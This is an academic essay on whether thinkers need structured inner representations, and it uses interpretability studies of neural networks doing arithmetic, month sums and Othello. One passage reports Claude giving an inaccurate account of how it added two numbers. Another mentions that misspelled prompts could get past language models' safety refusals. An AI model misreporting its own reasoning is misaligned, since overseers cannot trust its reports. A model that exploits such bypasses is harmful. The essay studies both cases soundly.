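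Hurley's answer depends on what we are trying to explain. If we want to know why a detective thought, at noon on Tuesday, that the butler was lying, we cite the vehicle of that particular thought. If we want to know why he can have thoughts of this type at all, we cite such things as his upbringing and the evolution of his species, which are not part of the vehicle. Hurley doubts that thought requires causal systematicity, but she suggests that if it does, the requirement should apply to whatever explains the type of thought, which can include things outside the thinker.

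She illustrates this with two characters who both speak, read and reason logically. Mycroft is a human being with syntactically structured vehicles in his brain, but a Martian philosopher programmed him and then abandoned him. He now does most of his thinking in an armchair. Marlowe has only an elaborate neural network with no syntactic structure, but he had an ordinary upbringing and education, and his conversations and other dealings with the world continue to adjust his network.

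Hurley thinks that Marlowe has a better claim than Mycroft to be a genuine thinker, and that if either is a mimic, it is Mycroft. The syntactic structure of the sentences Marlowe heard and spoke as he grew up helps to explain his abilities. The system made up of Marlowe and his linguistic environment can therefore be causally systematic even though the network in his head is not.

Hurley uses feedback to explain how a structured environment could shape an unstructured network. When Marlowe says something, other people answer, and their answers depend on how he put his words together. If he says that the cat chased the dog when he means the reverse, they may correct him. Their answers then change his network, and he may learn to combine words in ways he has never heard. So Marlowe's speech helps produce his ability to think, as well as being evidence of it. She objects to pictures of the mind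 that treat perception only as input and action only as output, with thought sandwiched between them, because they hide this effect of speech on thought.

She also leaves open whether a vehicle can extend outside the body. The vehicle of a geometrical proof might include the pen and paper when someone works it out on a page, but not when he does it in his imagination. She accepts that not every inner architecture makes language possible, and that only research can settle whether the architectures that make it possible have syntactic structure. She denies only that our conception of ourselves as thinkers already requires such structure.

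### Does the comparison show what she needs?

Comparing Mycroft with Marlowe cannot show that inner structure is unnecessary, because they differ in their histories and present lives as well as in how their brains work. If we trust Marlowe more, this may be because he grew up among people and still talks to them. A fairer test would compare him with a twin who had the same upbringing but syntactically structured vehicles. Many people would count both twins as thinkers, which would support Hurley. Someone convinced by Davies would reply that we are taking for granted that Marlowe's inferences have a shared cause.

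Mycroft is also a poor example of someone who fails Hurley's own test. If the Martian philosopher had structured thoughts and built Mycroft's brain accordingly, a structured source outside Mycroft explains why he has his abilities. Mycroft then satisfies causal systematicity in the sense Hurley proposes, but lacks regular contact with the world. It isn't obvious that this makes him a mimic, since he would immediately understand a conversation if he got up from his armchair and joined it.

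The opposite case is harder for Hurley. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Suppose Marlowe has a vast list of this kind instead of a network, and his linguistic upbringing put every entry there. His abilities would still come from a structured environment, but he would look much more like a mimic. Hurley can answer that she never meant to allow an architecture like this, and that a network can deal with cases outside its training. This is a good answer, but it depends on what is inside the thinker, so a suitable history is not enough.

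The same difficulty arises for particular inferences. Suppose thirty pupils have the same teacher and all give the right answer to a multiplication problem. The class can multiply because the teacher taught them. But one pupil may have used long multiplication, another remembered the answer, and a third copied it. We can't work out which of them understood the problem just from knowing who taught them.

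Davies can say something similar about Marlowe. Marlowe's upbringing may explain why he draws inferences of the form "P and Q, therefore P", but not why these premises led him to this conclusion on Tuesday. His network explains that, so no particular inference has to go unexplained. But if each inference has a different cause in the network, it remains unclear why we should count them all as exercises of one concept.

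Hurley can say that they belong together because the same upbringing produced them all. This explains why they agree, just as two clocks may agree because the same person set them. But Marlowe can also draw the inference from premises he has never met. His upbringing can affect a new inference only through the changes it made in him, so something in his present state must let him apply his old training to new cases. This is a reason to expect shared inner causes in anyone who generalizes widely, but it doesn't show that these causes have one part for each concept, or that they work like words in a sentence.

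Hurley's argument therefore succeeds against the claim that thinkers must have a full inner syntax, but it is less successful if she means that nothing inside a thinker needs to correspond to the pattern in their inferences.

### Is a network trained on text like Marlowe?

A large language model resembles Marlowe in some ways. It is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Nobody gives it a list of grammatical rules. People with structured languages wrote most of the text, which helps explain why the model can produce grammatical sentences, including new ones.

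But during most of this training the model reads rather than converses. If it predicts the wrong word, the training procedure adjusts its weights but the next sentence stays the same, whereas Marlowe may get a different reply when he says the wrong thing. Later stages of training can be more like his upbringing, because developers use people's judgments, or programs that check answers, to respond to what the model writes. Once the model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, while Marlowe's experiences keep changing his network. In this respect the model is more like Mycroft, whose maker had finished with him.

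The model also needs much more language than a person does. Griffiths and colleagues report that developers routinely train large models on trillions of words or parts of words, while estimates for human learners range from about 10 million to 100 million words. Even one trillion is 10,000 times the higher estimate. Developers often add computer code, and some use programs that check the steps of a model's reasoning. The model's environment is therefore full of explicit symbolic systems that a small child never encounters.

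Models that write out their reasoning may come close to Hurley's example of pen and paper. They produce a step in words, then use those words as input for the next step. Some of the structure in their reasoning is then on the page, whatever the network itself is like. But the network still has to produce each step and respond to it correctly, so the written reasoning doesn't settle how the network is structured inside.

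A more important difference for the argument is that Hurley invented Marlowe and so could stipulate that his network had no syntactic structure, but nobody can stipulate this for a real model. Griffiths and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, let information at one position in a text direct attention to another. This resembles the way a conventional computer looks up an item in memory. A language model might therefore have more in common with Mycroft's brain than its training suggests.

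### What networks can now do with new combinations

For a long time, networks often failed at tasks that required them to recombine what they had learned. Griffiths and colleagues report that even training on perfectly systematic data did not make networks generalize systematically, and that newer architectures alone did not solve the problem. So besides a structured environment, a network needs a way of learning that lets it use the structure.

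Meta-learning is one method that helps. Researchers give a network many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning. A task might show that "dax" means a red dot, "wif" means a green dot, and "dax fep" means three red dots. The network has to work out that "wif fep" means three green dots. In the next task the words have new meanings, so memorizing the old ones doesn't help. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used such tasks to train a network, which became much better at these combinations and made mistakes like those people make. Griffiths and colleagues say that networks trained this way match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do.

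Large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in their training. One wrote a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In one study that Griffiths and colleagues cite, about 67 per cent of the sentences that the early language model GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Mistakes can also produce novel structures, but the models studied usually obeyed the rules of syntax.

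Griffiths and colleagues also describe failures. Image generators sometimes attached a property to the wrong object or struggled with rare combinations. A misspelling or a change in capitalization could make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. A system that fully grasped the request should not be so easily affected by its spelling. These results were published by 2025, and some may not hold for the newest models.

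People are not perfectly systematic either. They lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, and they judge a logical argument more favourably when they already believe its conclusion. It would be unfair to demand perfect systematicity from networks if people can think without it. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that networks still lag behind people in compositional ability, but by less than ever before. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) goes further and argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's old challenge has lost much of its force, but that networks still face the harder challenge of forming a body of thought that is consistent and coherent as a whole. A system could recombine its concepts freely and still contradict itself from one answer to the next.

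This weakens the argument from behaviour to a language of thought. If networks can behave much as people do, human behaviour gives us less reason to assume that people's brains run on explicit symbols. Griffiths and colleagues think symbolic systems may still describe the problem a mind has to solve, even if the process that solves it isn't symbolic. A grammar, for example, could describe which sentences a speaker accepts without being stored in the speaker's head.

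Fodor and Pylyshyn could respond that successful networks have learned to implement a Classical system. Griffiths and colleagues treat this as a real possibility, but also allow that networks might work quite differently or fall somewhere in between. Behaviour at least counts against the simplest alternative, that a network stores a list of whole sentences. With 10,000 nouns, 1,000 verbs and 1,000 adjectives, there are 10¹⁷ sentences of the form "The old dog chased the black cat", far more than any training text could contain. A model that can handle nearly all of them must reuse some of its machinery across many sentences.

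But the speaker with 20 rules and the speaker with 21 would also understand the same sentences. To tell them apart, Davies had to ask what would happen if one of their rules changed. Researchers can run this kind of test on a neural network by changing something inside it and seeing which answers change together.

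## Do networks that calculate or play games mirror the rules of the task?

Arithmetic is a good test case because every sum has one right answer, most people know a textbook method for finding it, and researchers can train small networks that hardly ever make a mistake. Researchers can then work out how a network adds and compare its method with the textbook's.

### A network that adds by turning circles

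Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 when they reach 113, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

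The network soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on these rose rapidly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

By then the network was adding by rotation, as the hand of a clock does. The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 5, where 3 + 4 gives 2:

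1. The network places each number on a circle. Five numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. It stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.81 and −0.59 for 3, and 0.31 and −0.95 for 4.
2. It combines these values using two trigonometric identities, where a and b are the two angles: cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The results are −0.81 and 0.59, which is the position at 144 degrees, where 2 belongs.
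3. It gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the position it has just calculated. An exact match scores 1 and every other answer scores less.

The network does this on several circles at once and adds up the scores. In the table, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart on the first circle and 144 degrees apart on the second.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
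|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first circle | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score on the second circle | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores highest on both circles, while a wrong answer that scores fairly well on one scores badly on the other. Having more than one circle matters much more with 113 numbers, because on a single circle the second-best answer would score 0.998, and a tiny error could make the network choose it. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five circles. On one of them, each step from a number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn. Eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so 8 lies right beside 0 on this circle, though not on the others.

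Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. Just before the network produced its scores, its activations contained the cosines and sines that the identities predict, with more than 90 per cent of the variation explained in each case. A formula that adds up the cosine scores for the five circles explained 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the five circles, but slightly better than the intact network when they removed all the other frequencies instead.

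This network has the shared cause that Davies required, because the same five circles help to produce all 12,769 answers. Earlier in training it was more like his speaker who relies on a list. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles developed gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor, and that the sudden improvement came as training removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a common explanation, in which memorisation competes with the general method and a penalty on large weights favours the general method because it works with smaller ones. Researchers used this explanation to predict, correctly, that a network could later lose the general method.

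The circles mirror modular addition, but not the method most people would use. To add 100 and 20 modulo 113, we would probably get 120 first and then subtract 113, but nothing in the network corresponds to reaching 120. The numbers can also be out of their usual order, as on the circle where 0 lies between 8 and 105. Someone who looked only for the textbook method or the usual order could have concluded that the network had no method.

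### The clock and the pizza

Even a network that arranges numbers in circles may not add by rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, whose attention mechanism controls how much information passes from one position to another. The network can use this to multiply values together, which adding by rotation requires. In the other network, they fixed the attention so that it could not vary. Both networks learned to add and arranged the numbers in circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks combined the numbers differently. They called the rotation method Clock and the other Pizza.

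In the Pizza method, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. With a modulus of 5, the halfway point between 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees from the centre, and the halfway point between 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 72 degrees. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 5, and both halfway points are on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the halfway point. The area closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name.

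This method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the result gets weaker the closer they are to being opposite. On a circle with a radius of 1, the halfway point between 3 and 4 in the example is 0.81 from the centre, but the one between 0 and 2 is only 0.31 away.

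Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. A network's score for the right answer should depend on the distance between the two numbers if it uses Pizza, but not if it uses Clock. They devised a measure from 0 to 1 that is low when the score depends heavily on this distance. It was 0.85 for the standard network and 0.17 for the network with fixed attention. In the second network, the formula for Pizza explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each main circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. When the researchers left this network only one circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly and failed completely for certain distances. With three circles it answered 91.4 per cent correctly, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

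A researcher who probed for circles would have found them in both networks, with no reason to suspect that the networks used them differently. The numbers did correspond to circles in both cases, but this correspondence did not determine the method each network used.

Researchers now disagree about whether there are two methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the signals entering their main processing units. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, these signals formed a flat disc, the shape we would expect if a network added the two points rather than their angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock representation does not arise in practice. However, *Grokking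 Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks trained with a modulus of 31 that scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong and colleagues' measure, even higher than the original Clock network.

These results don't directly contradict each other, because one concerns early signals and the other concerns final scores. Two networks might start in the same way and still produce different patterns of scores. Whether they count as using the same algorithm then depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

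### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Networks like these only add, whereas a language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict all kinds of text, and its method can look very different. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced part of the network with a substitute built from 30 million features, traced how these features affected one another, and checked some of their conclusions by intervening on the original model.

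When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at the same time. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a total of about 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for totals ending in 5. Only the two paths together gave the exact answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The second path resembles part of the school method, since children also memorise that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But Lindsey and colleagues found no step in which the model carried a 1 into the tens column. It did not need one, because the rough estimate already favoured 95 over 85.

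The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

This intervention resembles Davies's test, in which one change corrects all the sentences that depend on a rule. Claude uses a single feature in many different tasks, so it does not store a separate answer for each. But the feature covers only one pair of final digits, and a model could have a separate feature for each of the 55 possible pairs, ignoring order. In this respect Claude is more like someone who has memorized a short list and uses it flexibly, whereas each circle in Nanda and colleagues' network contributes to every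 sum.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are ones where it succeeded. Even in these cases, the substitute network does not reproduce everything in the original. The two paths are therefore probably part of how Claude added, but there may have been others.

### Claude's explanation of its own method

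Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had arrived at 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features as before. Claude had described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way it had used.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. Most of those explanations presumably described the school method, and there is no reason to expect that learning to produce them would also give the model access to the features that do the adding.

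People can't report everything that happens inside them either, but the woman in Dennett's example doesn't claim to have observed how her visual system located the edges of the page. A closer comparison is someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 and, when asked how she knows, says you can add up eight sevens. Her explanation justifies the answer but doesn't describe how she arrived at it.

This is a single example, and Claude had first given its answer in one word. If a model writes out its working before it answers, a written "carry the 1" could help produce the answer. Researchers would have to test whether it did, for instance by changing the written step and seeing if the answer changed.

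Claude's answer is also a reason to be cautious about the suggestion that we might find out which belief Inspector Clouseau had relied on by asking how he would defend his conclusion. A good defence shows that someone knows what would support a conclusion, but it may be poor evidence of how he reached it.

### One method or many rules of thumb?

Two other groups studied addition in language models and reached conclusions that seem incompatible, although both examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and closely related versions of Llama.

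Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. The researchers found that the models represented each number by its position along a line and on four circles, an arrangement they call a generalized helix. Positions on the four circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. On the third circle, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so this circle represents the last digit.

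Kantamneni and Tegmark then tested whether GPT-J used the helix. They changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the activations for the new number with values calculated from the helix for the original one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for copying in the complete original activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. This control matters because, as Shea showed with the scrambled bee code, someone can always construct a match if any correspondence counts.

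The researchers concluded that the models add by rotating the helix, as in the Clock method. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 appear to build a helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the step in which the model applies the trigonometric identities, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not either. The interventions support the claim that GPT-J uses the helix to represent the numbers and their total, but it is less certain how the model gets from the numbers to the total.

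By contrast, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each respond to some pattern, rather than with a single method. For example, when Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. None of them picks out 158 by itself, but together they give it the highest score.

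The researchers found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and they could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time, accuracy on the sums it should help with fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. More heuristics applied to the sums that the model got wrong than to those it got right, but in total they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

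The two accounts are more similar than they appear. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a rule of thumb, but it also distinguishes the two positions on the circle that repeats after 2. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 picks out a position on the circle that repeats after 10. Nikankin and colleagues regard such circles as only part of the mechanism. They also acknowledge that people chose the categories of heuristic, and they counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped enough with the expected pattern. Different categories might have made the same neurons look more like parts of one procedure.

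Still, the two kinds of mechanism should produce different errors. A model that rotates a helix treats every number in the same way, so its errors should come from a lack of precision. Separate heuristics can have gaps, so a model that relies on them might fail on one sum and succeed on a very similar one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that simple heuristics and more general mechanisms coexist in the same model. They recommend asking which mechanisms perform a particular task, rather than whether language models in general rely on tricks. Claude's sum fits this view well, since Claude combined an estimate with a memorised table.

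### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out what month comes six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then turning 14 into February. Language models often represent the months on a circle, which matches the way months repeat, but Llama does not get its answer by moving six steps around that circle.

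Feucht and colleagues discovered this by copying activations between questions. When they copied the activations that represent the result in "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never the name of a month. If the model had already reduced the sum to a position on a circle of twelve months, the copied activations could not have distinguished 14 from 2. Conversely, when the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

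The addition takes place in layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that part of the layer, contribute to sums involving numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups, and each group works on circles that repeat after a particular number of steps, such as 2, 5 or 10. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses the example of 6 + 8, for which the circle that repeats after 2 gives 0 and the ones that repeat after 5 and 10 both give 4. These results fit 4, 14 and 24 equally well, so the model also needs the approximate size of the total. Claude also needed an approximate total when it added 36 and 59.

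Feucht and colleagues tested the number circles by changing positions on them, and the model's answers about months changed as predicted. But the changes had to be about ten times as strong as the normal signals, which suggests that other parts of the network also affect the answer.

Llama represents the months in a circle that matches their order in the calendar, but it does not use this circle for the addition. The addition takes place at the final word of the question, where a circular arrangement of the answers appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has found the total. The circle's match with the calendar therefore does not explain how the model adds.

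### The board inside Othello-GPT

Board games are a different kind of test, because a player has to keep track of a position that changes with every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. They gave it no rules and never showed it a board, yet nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Using probes, they could read from its activations which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. They then altered the activations to represent a different position, for example with one disc changed from black to white. The network's predictions changed to fit the new position,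 even when that position could never occur in a game.

At first, the researchers needed fairly complex probes to read the board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that much simpler probes worked if they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. The network did represent the board, but not in the categories the researchers had first looked for.

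This is good evidence that Othello-GPT mirrors the board and uses the match, but it doesn't show that the network mirrors the rules. In 2024 another group argued that Othello-GPT predicts moves with many separate heuristics. One might apply only when a disc is placed on a particular square and certain squares beside it are occupied. The rules of Othello cover every line on the board with one instruction, whereas a network could have separate instructions for separate lines. There are 960 possible combinations of the square where a player places a disc and the position of the disc at the other end of the line, and a network could cover them all with a fixed set of local rules. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics could be enough for a board game, but in arithmetic no heuristic is likely to work for every possible result.

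The two findings are compatible. Othello-GPT can have a model of the board and use a bag of local rules to update it and choose a move.

Davies's idea of revision suggests a way to test whether the network has a single rule for all lines. Researchers could train the network further on games with a new rule for changing the colour of discs, using examples from only one corner of the board. A network with a single rule should start to apply the change everywhere, while one with hundreds of local rules should change its predictions mainly in that corner.

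### Two ways to draw the same picture

Even two networks with identical outputs can differ in this way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. The values of any unit inside the network also form a picture, which makes the network unusually easy to examine.

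In one example, Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. Users of a website called Picbreeder had produced the first over many generations by choosing pictures they liked from slightly altered versions. The researchers produced the second by ordinary training. In the first network, many of the inner pictures corresponded to recognisable aspects of the skull, such as its symmetry, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the second, the inner pictures looked like disorganised patchworks, and changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the skull at once.

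Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network splits up information that belongs together, for example by drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the related point that two representations can produce the same outputs but respond differently when we intervene on them.

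Kumar and colleagues suggest that this kind of organisation may make large models worse at generalising, being creative and continuing to learn. Their reasoning is plausible. A network with one mechanism for both eyes can learn to make them larger with a single change, while a network that draws each eye separately has to learn the change twice and may get only one right. But the comparison does not test this, because a network that draws one fixed picture has no new cases to get right. The two networks also had very different histories, so it is hard to tell which part of the process led to the better organisation.

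Ordinary training does not always lead to such disorder. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied began by memorising and ended with five circles that it used for every sum. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks usually become simpler inside when they switch from memorising to a general method. The penalty on large weights probably helped, as did having a task that one short method covers completely. Language models have no such task, so we may not learn much about them from these small networks.

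Llama's calculations with months suggest how a lack of unity could lead to mistakes. The model answers 82 per cent of questions correctly when they involve at most twelve months, and most of its mistakes occur when the answer falls in the following year. It does worse with longer periods. When it fails to work out which month comes twenty months after October, for example, it may have added 10 and 20 correctly but failed to turn 30 into June. Among questions about months that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct total in 63 per cent of their interventions. Moving around its circle of months would have avoided the extra step, because 30 steps around a circle of twelve end at the same place as 6.

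But using one mechanism to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours also has an advantage, since improving it could help with all of them. Llama still has to learn separately how to turn a large total into a month, a day or an hour.

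## When is a match between a network and a higher-level account evidence?

Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and a researcher thinks it first adds a and b, stores the result, and then adds c. The network's answers can't show whether she is right, because adding b and c first would give the same totals. She has to change something inside the network, as Feucht and colleagues did with the months, and compare the effect with what her account predicts.

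### Swapping a stored sum

If the account is correct, the network stores 3 when it adds 1, 2 and 4, and then answers 7. When it adds 3, 4 and 5, it stores 7 and answers 12. The researcher runs the network on 3, 4 and 5 and copies the activations that should hold the stored 7. She then runs it on 1, 2 and 4, replacing the usual activations with the copied ones. Her account predicts that the network will add 7 and 4 and answer 11.

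Researchers call this an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as running a system on one input while giving chosen variables the values they would have for another input. Answers other than 11 would also tell the researcher something:

| What the copied activations hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| b + c | 1 + 9 = 10 |
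| The final total | 12 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 7 |

One correct prediction could be luck, so she repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. The proportion of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the predictions hold for every such swap, the account is a causal abstraction of the network, at least as far as this test can show. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). In *Causal Abstraction* (2023) they developed a general theory and used the accuracy to measure how closely an account fits a network. Researchers need this measure because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the strict definition is all-or-nothing.

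Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the network has already added a and b. If the copied activations held 3 and 4 separately, later layers could add both to the 4 from the other sum and still get 11. The researcher could check whether 5 and 2 produce the same activations there as 3 and 4.

### A value spread over several units

The stored sum may not have a unit of its own. Suppose s stands for a + b, and the network has one unit with activation s + 2c and another with activation 2s − c. When the inputs a, b and c are 1, 2 and 4, the activations are 11 and 2. When the inputs are 3, 4 and 5, the activations are 17 and 9. The next layer multiplies the first activation by 3, adds the second and divides by 5, which gives the correct totals of 7 and 12.

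Copying only the first unit would produce 10.6, and copying only the second would produce 8.4. But the researcher can convert the two activations into s and c, change s from 3 to 7, and convert back to activations, which are now 15 and 10. The network then outputs 11.

Such a reversible conversion is called an alignment map. Researchers seldom know the right map in advance, so they often train one using a method called distributed alignment search. They adjust the map until swaps produce the answers their account predicts, then test it on further examples. But a flexible enough map might learn to produce those answers whatever the network was doing.

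### How a map can make any account fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this danger is real. If alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even if the list never ends. This is true of sentences.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
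3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is less demanding than it sounds. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy it if we ignore rounding. The third assumption may fail for some networks, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

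The sum shows roughly why the theorem holds. Since every input produces distinct activations, a map can treat them as labels. A swap combines a label from 3, 4 and 5 with one from 1, 2 and 4, and the map can convert this combination into any activations that make the network answer 11. A different map could make the network answer 10, as the rival account predicts. In effect, each map contains a list of the answers its account needs.

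Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real language models. The task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. They tested the account that the model stores which of the two names comes first in the second part of the sentence and uses this to choose the answer. With complicated maps, Pythia models with random, untrained weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. These models could not do the task, so the account could not have described how they did it.

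Flexible maps can also hide differences that simpler maps reveal. In another experiment, a small network compared the items in each of two pairs and reported whether the pairs agreed, meaning that both pairs had matching items or neither did. With linear maps, which only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results, the researchers found the separate comparisons in early layers but much less clearly in the third. With non-linear maps, the comparisons seemed equally present in every layer.

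However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can find it. On one account, the small network copied the first item and used it later. This account did no better than about 50 per cent, even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this result to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

### Forty-five thousand accounts of one network

Unwanted matches can also arise without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second"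 and answer 1 if either check succeeds.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started with two algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might occur. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for both algorithms.

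The number of accounts rose quickly with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

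These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The 159 matches involve only two algorithms, so many of them differ only in where the algorithm occurs. XOR is also an unusually easy test because it has four possible inputs, so without noise there are only 16 ways to choose a pair of inputs for a swap. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 has over 163 million such pairs, which gives a wrong account many more chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical operations, the number of interpretations fell as the number of operations rose from one to four, though adding more made no clear difference. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but reasonably say that someone would have to show this.

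Whether the surplus matters depends on why we want an explanation. Two formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but predict the same results, so an engineer can use whichever is easier. Someone who only wants to control a network may not care which of two successful accounts is right. Dennett might even accept both as real patterns, like the beliefs that Brown and Jones ascribe to Ella. But anyone who claims that a network's parts mirror the steps of one algorithm needs evidence against the others.

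### Can a stone run a program?

Philosophers met a similar problem long before researchers began to interpret networks. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. A traffic light, for example, changes from red to green to amber and back to red. A stone on a beach is in a slightly different physical state each minute, if only because its temperature varies. If we call its states in the first and fourth minutes "red", its state in the second "green" and its state in the third "amber", the stone goes through the same sequence as the traffic light.

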